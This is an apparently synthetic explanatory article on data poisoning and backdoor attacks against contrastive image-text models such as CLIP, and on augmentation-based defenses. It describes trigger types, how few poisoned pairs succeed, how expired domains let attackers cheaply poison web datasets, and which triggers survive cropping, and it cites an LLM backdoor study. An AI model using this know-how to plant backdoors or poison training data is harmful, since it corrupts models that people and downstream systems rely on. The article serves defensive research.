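# Augmentation-based defenses against poisoning of contrastive image-text pretraining

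## How image-text pretraining works and how it is poisoned

Contrastive image-text pretraining trains a vision model on images from the web and the text that accompanies them, without hand-made labels. The best-known model trained this way is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Nobody reads such pairs one by one before training, so an attacker can plant an error of their choice in the model by publishing poisoned pairs, which are images with captions chosen to mislead it. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) showed that a few hundred poisoned pairs among three million can be enough, and that for some attacks only a handful are needed.

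Augmentation-based defenses against poisoning randomly alter images and captions, either during training or when the model is repaired afterwards. Each alteration, such as cropping an image or swapping two words in a caption, is called an augmentation. Why this might or might not help depends on the training objective.

### The training objective

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector with as many numbers. CLIP then rescales every vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters. The similarity of an image and a caption is the inner product of their rescaled vectors, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

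Training proceeds in batches. A batch of N pairs allows N² combinations of an image with a caption, of which N are real. The image-text loss is low when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and each caption more similar to its own image than to the other images:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\langle I_k,T_j\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

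Here $I_j$ and $T_j$ are the vectors of the j-th image and its caption. Each fraction in the first sum is the probability of picking the right caption for an image, and each fraction in the second is the probability of picking the right image for a caption. The loss is symmetric because it weights both directions equally.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Without it, the loss would hardly distinguish a good match from a bad one, because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1. Radford and colleagues initialized it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, with a minimum of 0.01.

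### One batch, worked through

Suppose we have photos of a dog, a truck and a bowl of soup, each paired with a true caption. Partway through training, the similarities might be as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | "a dog on the grass" | "a parked truck" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| truck photo | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| soup photo | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

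Dividing the dog photo's row by a temperature of 0.1 gives 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.6, which sum to 24.5. The dog caption gets a probability of 20.1/24.5, or 0.82, so the photo contributes −log 0.82, about 0.20, to the loss. The truck and soup photos contribute 0.24 and 0.27. The same calculation down the columns gives 0.17, 0.24 and 0.31 for the three captions. The average of all six contributions is 0.24. A model that gave all three options equal probability would have a loss of 1.10.

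Now suppose an attacker replaces the dog caption with "a ripe banana", which has a similarity of 0.05 to the dog photo, 0.05 to the truck photo and 0.10 to the soup photo. The dog photo's row is now 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. The banana caption paired with it gets a probability of only 0.27, so the photo's contribution to the loss rises from 0.20 to 1.29, and the batch average rises from 0.24 to 0.62. Most of the loss now comes from this one pair, and training will adjust the model to reduce it.

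The gradient of the loss shows which way training moves the vectors. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) derives it for losses of this type. The pull towards the matching item has strength (1 − p)/τ, where p is the probability of the match. This equals the total strength of the pushes away from all the other items. For the dog photo with its true caption, the pull was 10 × 0.18 = 1.8. With the false caption, it is 10 × 0.73 = 7.3, about four times as strong, and it points towards "a ripe banana". The loss also pushes the photo away from the truck caption with strength 4.5 and from the soup caption with strength 2.7. The caption's half of the loss adds a second pull of equal size between the photo and the false caption.

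Nothing in this batch keeps the photo near the word "dog", and a larger batch makes the problem worse. The loss pushes the photo hardest away from the most similar caption it isn't paired with. If another pair adds a true dog caption with a similarity of 0.30 to the poisoned photo, that caption takes 77% of the probability in the photo's row, and the photo moves away from it fastest even though the photo does show a dog.

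Training could also lower the loss by moving the caption vector toward the image vector, which would not help an attacker who wants images misclassified. Carlini and Terzis explain that training mainly moves the image vector when the same image is paired with several different captions about the attacker's label, because moving one image vector is simpler than moving all the caption vectors.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, point out that true pairs reinforce each other because thousands of dog photos with dog captions change the network in roughly the same direction. A poisoned pair, such as a dog photo with a banana caption, lacks this reinforcement, so the photo's similarity to the false caption rises more slowly early in training. Several defenses exploit this lag.

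### Two kinds of attack

Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one specific image, such as a photo of a dog. The image itself is unaltered, and the model still classifies every other dog photo correctly. A backdoor makes the model assign a chosen label to any image that contains a trigger, which may be a patch, an overlay or a distortion. The attacker adds the trigger to various training images and pairs them with captions about the chosen label, so the image encoder learns to treat the trigger as if it were the object the label describes.

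In a poisoned model, adding the trigger to an image moves its vector away from the original's. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) measured this by comparing 500 ordinary images with triggered copies. The average distance between the two versions, calculated as 2 minus twice the cosine, was 0.4 in a clean model and 1.62 in a poisoned one, which corresponds to a fall in cosine from 0.8 to about 0.2. The triggered images formed a separate cluster. Carlini and Terzis also found that any two images with the trigger had a similarity of about 0.78, while two natural images typically have 0.1.

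Four triggers recur in tests of defenses:

- BadNet is a small visible patch. The name comes from *BadNets* (2017), in which a mark the size of a sticky note turned stop signs into speed-limit signs for a traffic-sign detector.
- Blended is a faint overlay across the whole image, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017).
- WaNet is a slight, smooth warping of the image that people rarely notice, from *WaNet* (2021).
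- Label-consistent attacks add a trigger but keep the true caption. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, designed them for labeled datasets, where a wrong label would make an inspector suspicious.

In the CLIP version of the label-consistent attack, the attacker adds the patch to images whose captions already name the target. The captions still match the images, so this trigger is the hardest of the four to find by comparing the two. Bansal and colleagues trained models with 1,500 poisoned pairs in three million, a poison rate (poisoned pairs as a share of all pairs) of 0.05%. The first three triggers then worked on more than 99% of test images and the label-consistent one on 84%.

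### The usual augmentations

The standard image augmentations come from image-only training. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced SimCLR, which takes a random crop covering between 8% and 100% of the image, flips it left to right half the time, distorts its colors (which can include converting it to grayscale), and blurs it half the time. For text, most of the defenses borrow from *EDA* (2019), or "easy data augmentation", which replaces words with synonyms, inserts synonyms at random places, swaps two words, or deletes words at random.

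The original CLIP training run used random square crops as its only augmentation and left the captions unchanged. A defender could add many more augmentations, and there is some reason to think that more variety reduces the influence of individual pairs. *Captured by Captions* (2025) measured how strongly CLIP memorizes individual training pairs. When training used five diffusion-generated variants of each image instead of the single original, the memorization score fell from 0.438 to 0.424 and accuracy rose from 63.1% to 64.6%. The drop in memorization is small and came from generated variants rather than crops and flips, but it is the kind of change a defender would want.

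Altering an image or its caption can make them stop matching. *UniCLIP* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image captioned as a red apple to the right of some sliced green ones. Flipping the image makes "right" wrong, converting it to grayscale makes "red" and "green" wrong, and cropping it can remove the green apples. Similarly, swapping "dog" and "cat" in the caption "a dog chasing a cat" describes a different event, and deleting a word can remove the only important noun. Image-only training avoids this problem because the altered image only has to match another copy of itself.

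Lee and colleagues measured the cost on three million pairs, with three augmented views of each image. Their model reached 24.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photos in 1,000 classes, when all three views had mild augmentation, and 22.6% when all three had strong augmentation. One mild and two strong views gave 24.8%. When they also supplied the final layers of the image side with a description of the augmentation applied, the all-strong version rose to 26.4% and the mixed one to 27.8%. Much of the loss, then, came from the mismatch with the caption and not from the distortion of the image as such. (The better versions also had a somewhat larger final network, but enlarging it without the description gained nothing.)

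Some augmentations probably do more damage than others. In the same work, a plain CLIP model scored a photo of red apples against the captions "red apples" and "gray apples". Converting the photo to grayscale switched the higher-scoring caption, with margins of 0.65 before and 0.83 after on the model's scale. When the captions listed a row of fruit from the left or from the right, the margins were 0.04 before the image was flipped and 0.10 after. These are single examples, but they suggest that CLIP's vectors encode a good deal about color and very little about left and right. If so, a flip does less harm than a color change.

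One can also avoid the mismatch. *Augment the Pairs* (Yi, Uzkent and colleagues, 2023) skips the color change when the caption contains a color word, and swaps "left" and "right" in the caption when it flips the image. It does this for models that locate objects named in a caption, where such errors do the most harm. *SIGMA* (2026) measured how often the problem arises in a related task, finding the edited region of an image from a written instruction. Side-specific words appeared in 5.7% of the training instructions, so flipping half the images made about 2.9% of the samples wrong. Skipping those flips improved agreement with human annotations. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead names the augmentation in the text prompt, so that the text stays true of the altered image.

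A false pair made by a random flip is still much less dangerous than a poisoned one. Random errors push the model in different directions and largely cancel out, while the attacker's all push it toward the same label. The random errors do still reduce the model's accuracy.

### How to measure an attack and a defense

CLIP can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The text encoder converts a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", into a vector, and CLIP assigns an image to the class whose text vector is closest to the image's own. The other common test is a linear probe, which freezes the image encoder and trains a linear classifier on its vectors with labeled images. A linear probe measures only the quality of the image vectors, while zero-shot classification also depends on how well they align with the text vectors.

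Clean accuracy is accuracy on test images that nobody has attacked. It shows how much a defense reduces the model's ordinary performance, but its significance depends on the scale of the experiment. The undefended models of Bansal and colleagues, trained on three million pairs, have a zero-shot clean accuracy on ImageNet of about 19%, compared with 59.6% for OpenAI's CLIP with the same type of image encoder. A defense that preserves accuracy in such an experiment has therefore been shown to do so only for a fairly weak model.

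Attack success rate is the share of attacked test images that the model assigns to the attacker's label. For a backdoor, these are images from other classes with the trigger added. The rate can differ between zero-shot classification and a linear probe, so it means little unless the method is known. Carlini and Terzis found backdoors that worked in zero-shot classification but not in a linear probe, while in one test by Bansal and colleagues, a linear probe on a poisoned encoder still gave the attacker's label 90% of the time.

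For targeted poisoning, the success rate is much coarser because each attack targets a single image. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted the share in which the attack worked. To save computing time, Yang and colleagues attacked 16 different images within one training run and counted how many the model got wrong in the intended way. Their success rate therefore moves in steps of 1/16, or 6.25 percentage points. Their main finding, a drop from 93.75% to 12.5%, means that the attack succeeded on 2 images instead of 15.

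That is a large drop, and chance does not explain it. But 16 images are too few to measure the remaining risk precisely. Suppose a defense lets through 0 of 16 attacks. If the true success rate is r and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − r)^16. This falls to 5% at r = 1 − 0.05^(1/16), which is about 0.17, so a score of 0% is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 17%. Two successes in 16 (12.5%) are compatible with true rates from about 2% to 38%, so defenses that score 0% and 12.5% may well be equally good.

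Even this is optimistic, because the 16 attempts are not independent. They share one model, one random starting point and one ordering of the data, and more of them might succeed in another training run. Showing with the same confidence that the success rate is below 1% would require about 300 targets with no successes.

Backdoor tests measure how one model responds to one trigger far more precisely, because they use many images. Yang and colleagues used 300 triggered images, and Bansal and colleagues used the ImageNet validation set of 50,000. These tests don't show how well the defense would work on another training run or against another trigger.

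### Where a defender can step in

Before training, a defender can filter the data. This requires access to the whole dataset and a way to tell poisoned pairs from clean ones, usually a CLIP model already known to be clean, which scores how well each image fits its caption. Web datasets already go through automatic cleaning, such as the removal of duplicates, but it is not meant as a security measure. When Bansal and colleagues flagged the pairs with the lowest similarity under OpenAI's CLIP, they caught 65% of 1,500 BadNet pairs and 54% of the Blended ones, but only three of 1,500 label-consistent pairs. Far fewer than 1,500 poisoned pairs can be enough for an attack, so an attack may still succeed even if the filter misses only a third of them.

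During training, a defender can change the loss, the augmentations, or the captions that the images are matched with. Defenders often add a unimodal loss, which pulls an image or a text towards an altered copy of itself. They do not need to know which pairs are poisoned, but they do need control over the pretraining run, and anyone who discovers the poison afterwards has to pay for that run again. A university group can afford this at a few million pairs, but at 400 million the decision falls to the few organizations that train such models.

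After training, a defender can repair the finished model by training it a little further on clean data. This is the only option for someone who has downloaded a model and has neither its training data nor the budget to start over. It requires the model's weights, modest computing power and a set of clean pairs; Bansal and colleagues used 100,000. It is hard to be sure that pairs are clean, since they tend to come from the same web as the poisoned ones. Bansal and colleagues assumed that their copy of the dataset, downloaded in January 2022, was clean before they added their own poison. That assumption is reasonable in an experiment, but a practitioner has to establish that the data is clean.

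The literature sometimes confuses when a defense acts. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, a recent review by Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), describes CleanCLIP as a defense used during pretraining, but CleanCLIP repairs a model that is already poisoned. The mistake matters because a loss that removes a backdoor when the data are clean may not prevent one when the batch contains poisoned pairs.

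## How many poisoned pairs to plan for

A defender needs to know how small an attack can be and still work. Experiments show this fairly clearly for datasets of three million training pairs. It is much less clear at 400 million pairs or more, because it depends on whether the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs or a fixed share of the dataset.

### The smallest attacks that worked

Carlini and Terzis attacked models trained on Conceptual Captions, a set of three million image-text pairs from the web, and on a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photos. For targeted poisoning, they trained 32 models, chose the target images and wrong labels at random, and used between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs per target. On Conceptual Captions, three poisoned pairs in three million (0.0001%) caused the intended error in zero-shot classification 40% of the time. At the same poison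 rate on YFCC, 15 pairs in 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time.

These percentages are rough. Out of 32 models, a 40% success rate is about 13 successes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 59%. But an attack that takes only three poisoned pairs can be worth trying even if it sometimes fails.

Backdoors took more poisoned pairs than targeted attacks. Measuring them also took far more computing, because each backdoor needed its own model, while several targeted attacks can share one training run. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models at each of three poison rates, which used about 10,000 GPU-hours. With 300 poisoned pairs in three million (0.01%), the backdoor worked 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower clean accuracy, so ordinary testing would have missed the attack.

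Larger models were easier to backdoor. The experiment that tested this used eight models per setting and, to save compute, replaced the success rate with a score for how much more alike two triggered images are than two ordinary ones. A score near zero means the backdoor failed. In models with one million parameters, the backdoor always failed. With five million parameters, the score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Models trained on web-scale data are usually larger still, which probably helps the attacker, although this experiment stopped at 30 million.

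Attacks on supervised learning typically needed a much larger share of the data. Carlini and Terzis put the average at 1% for attacks that leave the labels unchanged. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 1% to 10% for supervised attacks in general. At 1%, an attacker would have to poison four million of the 400 million pairs used to train OpenAI's CLIP.

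However, part of this contrast comes from dataset size. Many supervised experiments use about 50,000 images, and 1% of those is 500, at least as many as a CLIP backdoor requires. The more important difference may be that people check the labels in supervised datasets but not the captions in web data.

Bansal and colleagues found that even fewer pairs can plant a backdoor. Before testing their repair method, they trained undefended models on Conceptual Captions with different numbers of BadNet pairs, and then with different amounts of clean data:

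| Poisoned pairs | All training pairs | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | 95.3% |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 98.1% |
| 1,500 | 3 million | 0.05% | 99.9% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 million | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 1,500 | 0.5 million | 0.3% | 99.7% |

The same 300 pairs in the same dataset therefore gave 98% success here and 50% in the earlier work. The number of exposures to poisoned pairs does not explain the gap, since 75 pairs over 64 passes through the data make 4,800 exposures, while 300 pairs over the 30 passes of Carlini and Terzis make 9,000. Two other differences might explain it. Bansal and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs instead of 1,024, so each poisoned pair had more weight in an update. Their false captions were also worded like the class descriptions used in zero-shot classification, whereas the earlier backdoors used captions already in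 the dataset. Nobody has tested these differences separately, but the gap shows that the number of pairs an attacker needs depends on the training setup, the captions and the size of the dataset.

### How attackers reach a web-scale dataset

All these experiments assume that the attacker can get pairs into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined whether that is realistic. Most large image-text datasets are lists of links and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. When the domain that hosts an image expires, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. Later users then download the new image but still get the original caption, because it is stored in the list.

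In 2022, expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, an open list of about 400 million pairs, and 1.51% of those in COYO-700M, a similar list of about 700 million. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M (about 200,000 images) and 0.10% of COYO-700M (about 750,000). At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of either dataset cost no more than $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000.

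Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already poisoned Conceptual Captions or LAION-400M in this way and found none. They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M and trained one CLIP model on it. The attack used 1,000 poisoned pairs for each of 20 target images, and the attacker controlled only the images in those pairs. It aimed to make the model give ten of the targets a wrong ImageNet label, and succeeded for six. The other ten targets were harmless images that it aimed to make a CLIP-based safety filter flag as unsafe, and it succeeded for nine. Targeted poisoning is therefore possible at 400 million pairs, although six wrong labels out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%.

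Dataset maintainers have since made this route harder. Carlini and colleagues asked them to publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. By the 2024 version of the paper, hashes were available for Conceptual Captions, its 12-million-pair successor, LAION-400M, and all three parts of LAION-5B, which lists more than five billion pairs. The most popular download tool, img2dataset, had a new option to check them. COYO-700M had only perceptual hashes, which still match after small changes to an image, but an attacker can fool them. Three other web-scale datasets, released in 2023 after the attack became public, had no hashes.

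The check also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode images for innocent reasons, and a strict check rejects those images too, so many users have a reason to leave it off. A hash also doesn't help against a pair that was already poisoned when the maintainer compiled the list.

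### Poison rates per target and in total

Some papers calculate the poison rate for each target and others for the whole attack. The LAION-400M experiment used 1,000 poisoned pairs for each of its 20 targets, which is 0.00025% of the data per target and 0.005% (20,000 pairs) in total. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), an attack that generates its false captions with a language model, used 35 poisoned pairs for each of 24 target images in a dataset of one million, which is 0.0035% per target and 0.084% (840 pairs) in total.

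The rate per target gives an estimate of how much poisoned data an attacker needs to cause a single error. The total matters for judging a defense, because a defense tested on 24 targets at once faces 24 times as many poisoned pairs as it would from an attacker with one target. A method that looks for clusters of suspicious pairs might detect the larger attack more easily.

Percentages this small are also easy to misprint, so the number of pairs is safer to compare. Carlini and Terzis give their lowest backdoor rate as 0.0005% in the text, but their plot starts at 150 pairs, which is 0.005%. In an appendix, Carlini and colleagues give 1,000 pairs in 400 million as 0.000025%, which is also too low by a factor of ten.

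### Does the count or the fraction matter?

Suppose 300 poisoned pairs are enough for an attack to succeed in a dataset of three million. In a dataset of 400 million, the attacker would need 40,000 pairs if success depends on the fraction poisoned, but still only 300 if it depends on the count.

Bansal and colleagues' results on undefended models don't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs or on their fraction of the dataset. Using 1,500 poisoned pairs worked about equally well in datasets of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 million pairs, but success was close to its maximum in all three cases. The lowest of these poison rates was 0.05%, and in the same table success is already 95% at 0.0025%, so the attack would still work after a sixfold dilution whether the number or the fraction matters. The three models with 75, 300 and 1,500 poisoned pairs don't settle the question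 either, because the dataset stayed the same size and the number and the fraction rose together. A useful test would start from an attack that works about half the time, then change the size of the dataset while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed.

Carlini and Terzis came closer to such a test. They kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed and varied the dataset from 50,000 to three million pairs, again using the similarity score and eight models per setting. With 300 poisoned pairs, the score stayed about the same at every dataset size. With 75, it stayed steady up to one million pairs, then fell at two and three million. They concluded that the dataset can grow without weakening the attack as long as the model is trained on enough poisoned pairs.

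This is a reasonable reading, but a minimum poisoned fraction would explain the results just as well. The attack with 75 pairs worked at 0.0075% (one million training pairs) and weakened at 0.00375% (two million). The attack with 300 pairs was never tested below 0.01%. If the minimum were about 0.005%, 300 pairs would start to fail at around six million training pairs, more than the largest dataset in the experiment. The experiment does rule out that success is proportional to the fraction.

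*ToxicTextCLIP* includes the reverse test, which fixes the poison rate and varies the dataset size. Attack success rose quickly as the dataset grew, then leveled off. If only the poisoned fraction mattered, success should have stayed flat, so a CLIP attack seems to need some minimum number of poisoned pairs. But the number of poisoned pairs grew with the dataset, so the test cannot show whether a fixed number would still work as clean data is added.

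The clearest evidence for a fixed count comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 text-only models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models had more than 20 times as much clean training text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The pattern was similar when they fine-tuned existing models on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

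Unlike the CLIP experiments, this experiment includes a poison count that fails, a count that works, and a large change in the amount of clean data. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites it as evidence that, in general, the number of poisoned samples matters and the rate does not, but that goes further than the evidence. Souly and colleagues studied a few simple backdoors in models that predict text, and they note that more complex behavior might take more data. Their larger models also trained on more text, as is normal in practice, so these models' greater ability to learn from few examples may have offset the dilution of the poisoned samples. The same could happen with CLIP, where larger models were also easier to backdoor, but no published experiment appears to have varied the count and the dataset size separately above a few million pairs.

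There is some reason to expect that adding clean data weakens targeted poisoning more than it weakens backdoors. Clean images almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of them gives the model little evidence against the backdoor. The same is true of a trigger phrase in a language model. In targeted poisoning, the target is an ordinary photo. If it shows a dog, every additional dog photo with a true caption teaches the model to classify the target correctly.

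The few results at larger sizes fit this idea. Three poisoned pairs in three million worked 40% of the time, and 35 in one million worked for 23 of 24 targets (96%) in *ToxicTextCLIP*. In LAION-400M, 1,000 pairs worked for six of the ten targets that were meant to get a wrong label, though they should almost always have worked if only the count mattered. Matching the fraction of 35 in one million would have required 14,000 pairs, so 1,000 did better than a strict fraction rule might suggest. The comparison is weak, because the experiments used different image encoders and ways of choosing captions, and the datasets differ in quality. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, for example, backdoors with a trigger in the text needed 50 to 75 pairs to become effective on Conceptual Captions and 75 to 250 on YFCC, whose captions are noisier.

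### What this implies at 400 million and five billion pairs

The table below extends three results from three million pairs to larger datasets under both rules. The counts for targeted poisoning are per target.

| Result at 3 million pairs | Rule | 3 million | 400 million | 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning, 40% success (Carlini and Terzis) | Fixed fraction, 0.0001% | 3 | 400 | 5,000 |
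| | Fixed count | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Backdoor, 95% success (Bansal and colleagues) | Fixed fraction, 0.0025% | 75 | 10,000 | 125,000 |
| | Fixed count | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Backdoor, 50% success (Carlini and Terzis) | Fixed fraction, 0.01% | 300 | 40,000 | 500,000 |
| | Fixed count | 300 | 300 | 300 |

At five billion pairs, the two rules differ by a factor of about 1,700. For targeted poisoning, this hardly changes whether an attacker can carry out the attack, because even 400 pairs are fewer than the 1,000 per target that Carlini and colleagues could obtain through expired domains.

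For backdoors, it matters a great deal whether the attacker needs a fixed fraction of the dataset or a fixed number of pairs. For $60, an attacker can buy 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, but their captions cover many subjects and cannot be changed, and a backdoor needs captions about one label. Even among the 200,000 images that $1,000 would buy, a fifth of the captions would have to mention that label to supply 40,000 useful pairs. If the attack needs a fixed fraction, expired domains alone would probably not be enough, and the attacker would have to publish tens of thousands of new pairs and hope that the next dataset includes them. If it needs only a fixed count of 300, suitable captions are easy to find, because cheap domains offered at least 1,000 for each of the ten labels in the LAION-400M experiment.

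The evidence does not rule out that a backdoor needs the same number of poisoned pairs at any dataset size, so a cautious defender of a 400-million-pair run should plan for backdoors of 75 to 300 pairs. For targeted poisoning, 1,000 pairs per target is the only number shown to work at that size, but nobody has shown that fewer would fail.

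## Adding augmentation and unimodal losses during pretraining

The simplest way to defend a pretraining run is to keep all the pairs, including the poisoned ones, and change only the inputs or the loss. A defender can replace the original images and captions with altered copies in the image-text loss, or leave that loss as it is and add unimodal losses that use altered copies. In tests from 2023, replacing the inputs almost eliminated a backdoor when training on 100,000 pairs, while adding unimodal losses left three of four backdoors working when training on three million pairs.

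### How the two procedures work

Suppose the training data contain the dog photo with the false caption "a ripe banana". If the defender augments the inputs, then in each pass through the data the image encoder gets a new crop of the photo with different colors, and the text encoder gets a slightly different caption. The image-text loss trains the encoders to give these two altered versions similar embeddings. The pair is still false, but the model rarely sees it in the same form twice.

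If the defender adds unimodal losses instead, the image-text loss keeps pulling the original photo toward the original caption. The new terms pull the photo toward an altered copy of itself and away from altered copies of the other images in the batch, and they treat the captions in the same way. Bansal and colleagues write the combined loss as follows:

$$L_{\text{combined}} = \lambda_1 L + \lambda_2 L_{\text{uni}}$$

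$$L_{\text{uni}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $L$ is the image-text loss, and $\tilde I_j$ and $\tilde T_j$ are the vectors of the altered image and the altered caption. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two losses, and both default to 1.

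No term in $L_{\text{uni}}$ compares an image with a caption, so the loss cannot directly counteract the false pairing. It also doesn't stop the photo's vector from moving toward that of "a ripe banana", because the same encoder processes the photo and its copy, and both vectors can move together without raising the unimodal loss. Any protection has to be indirect. For example, the loss may lead the encoder to give all dog photos similar vectors, which would make it harder to move one away from the others.

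Researchers first added unimodal losses to make CLIP more accurate. *SLIP* (Mu, Kirillov and colleagues, 2021) adds an image-only loss that uses two strongly altered copies of each image, while the image-text loss uses a mild crop covering 50–100% of the image. On 15 million pairs, this raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 37.6% to 42.8%. When Mu and colleagues used the strong alterations in the image-text loss instead, accuracy fell to 36.3%. Strong crops and flips on their own lowered accuracy to 36.0%, while color changes and blur raised it slightly, to 38.4%. This is surprising because color changes seemed to do more harm than flips in the single-image tests of Lee and colleagues. The aggressive cropping may explain the difference, since SLIP's comparison did not separate crops from flips.

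DeCLIP, from Li, Liang and colleagues' *Supervision Exists Everywhere* (2021), combines the two procedures. It adds an image-only loss and a text-only loss, and also applies the image-text loss to altered images and captions and to similar captions from other pairs. Trained on 88 million pairs, it reached 62.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56.9% for a plain CLIP model trained on the same data. Neither paper tested poisoned data, so we can't assume that the augmentation in these recipes protects a run that uses them.

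### Augmented inputs on 100,000 pairs

Yang and colleagues' defense, RoCLIP, augments inputs and re-matches images to captions from a pool. In an ablation, they tested the augmentation alone. They trained on 100,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions for 30 epochs (passes through the data), with 15 poisoned pairs for targeted poisoning (0.015%) and 90 for a backdoor (0.09%). The backdoor trigger was a 16-pixel square, always in the top left corner. They used the usual augmentations for images and EDA for captions.

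| | Plain CLIP | CLIP with augmented inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning success | 75% | 12.5% |
| Backdoor success | 42.3% | 0.33% |
| Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | 62.1% | 72.9% |
| Linear probe, CIFAR-100 | 37.4% | 48.4% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photos in 10 and 100 classes. In this experiment, the defense was effective and improved the image vectors, and it added only about 6% to the training time.

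The backdoor result is clear for this model and this trigger. If the test used 300 triggered images, as in the main experiments, 0.33% is a single image. Another table in the same paper gives 37.5% instead of 42.3% for the undefended model, but this doesn't change the conclusion. The targeted result is less precise. All the targeted rates in these small tests are multiples of 12.5%, which is consistent with 8 or 16 target images. The number of successful attacks would then have fallen from 6 to 1 or from 12 to 2. Either drop is unlikely to be chance, but there are too few images to estimate how often such an attack would still succeed.

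Image augmentation probably weakens targeted poisoning because the encoder can no longer memorize the exact pixels of one fixed image. It has to connect many different views of a dog to "banana", and those views look more like other dog photos, which have correct captions. Text augmentation can also delete or replace the word that names the attacker's label. Yang and colleagues did not test image and text augmentation separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

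The gain in accuracy may not carry over to larger datasets. A model that sees the same 100,000 pairs 30 times can easily overfit, and augmentation counteracts this. Mu and colleagues note that CLIP needed less augmentation because it was trained on 400 million pairs. In their own experiment with 15 million pairs, strong augmentation in the image-text loss lowered linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 66.5% to 65.2%. The RoCLIP ablation measured accuracy only with linear probes, which do not test whether the model still matches images to the right text.

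### Which triggers survive a crop

The position of the trigger may explain much of the backdoor result. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, a square crop of half the area has sides of 224/√2, or about 158 pixels. Its left and top edges can each lie anywhere from 0 to 66 pixels from the corresponding edge of the image. If the trigger is a 16-pixel patch in the top left corner, the crop includes part of it only when both distances are less than 16 pixels. The probability is 16/66, or 0.24, for each distance and 0.24² for both, so only about 6% of crops show any part of the patch, and almost none show all of it.

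Cropping is much less likely to remove a patch at a random position, because most positions lie in the middle of the image, which nearly every crop overlaps. The table gives the share of random square crops in which at least part of the trigger remains. For the two ranges, the calculation assumes that all crop areas in the range are equally likely.

| Crop area | Patch in the corner | Patch at a random position | Whole-image overlay |
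|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 67% | 100% |
| 50–100%, as in SLIP's image-text loss | 46% | 90% | 100% |
| 8–100%, as in SimCLR | 26% | 68% | 100% |

With SimCLR's range of crop sizes, the corner patch survives more often than with half-area crops because some crops keep nearly the whole image. Still, a backdoor with 90 corner patches would behave roughly like one with 24, and the backdoor with 90 already succeeded on fewer than half of the test images. This estimate is crude because a partial patch is a weaker signal than a whole one, and blur and color changes weaken it further.

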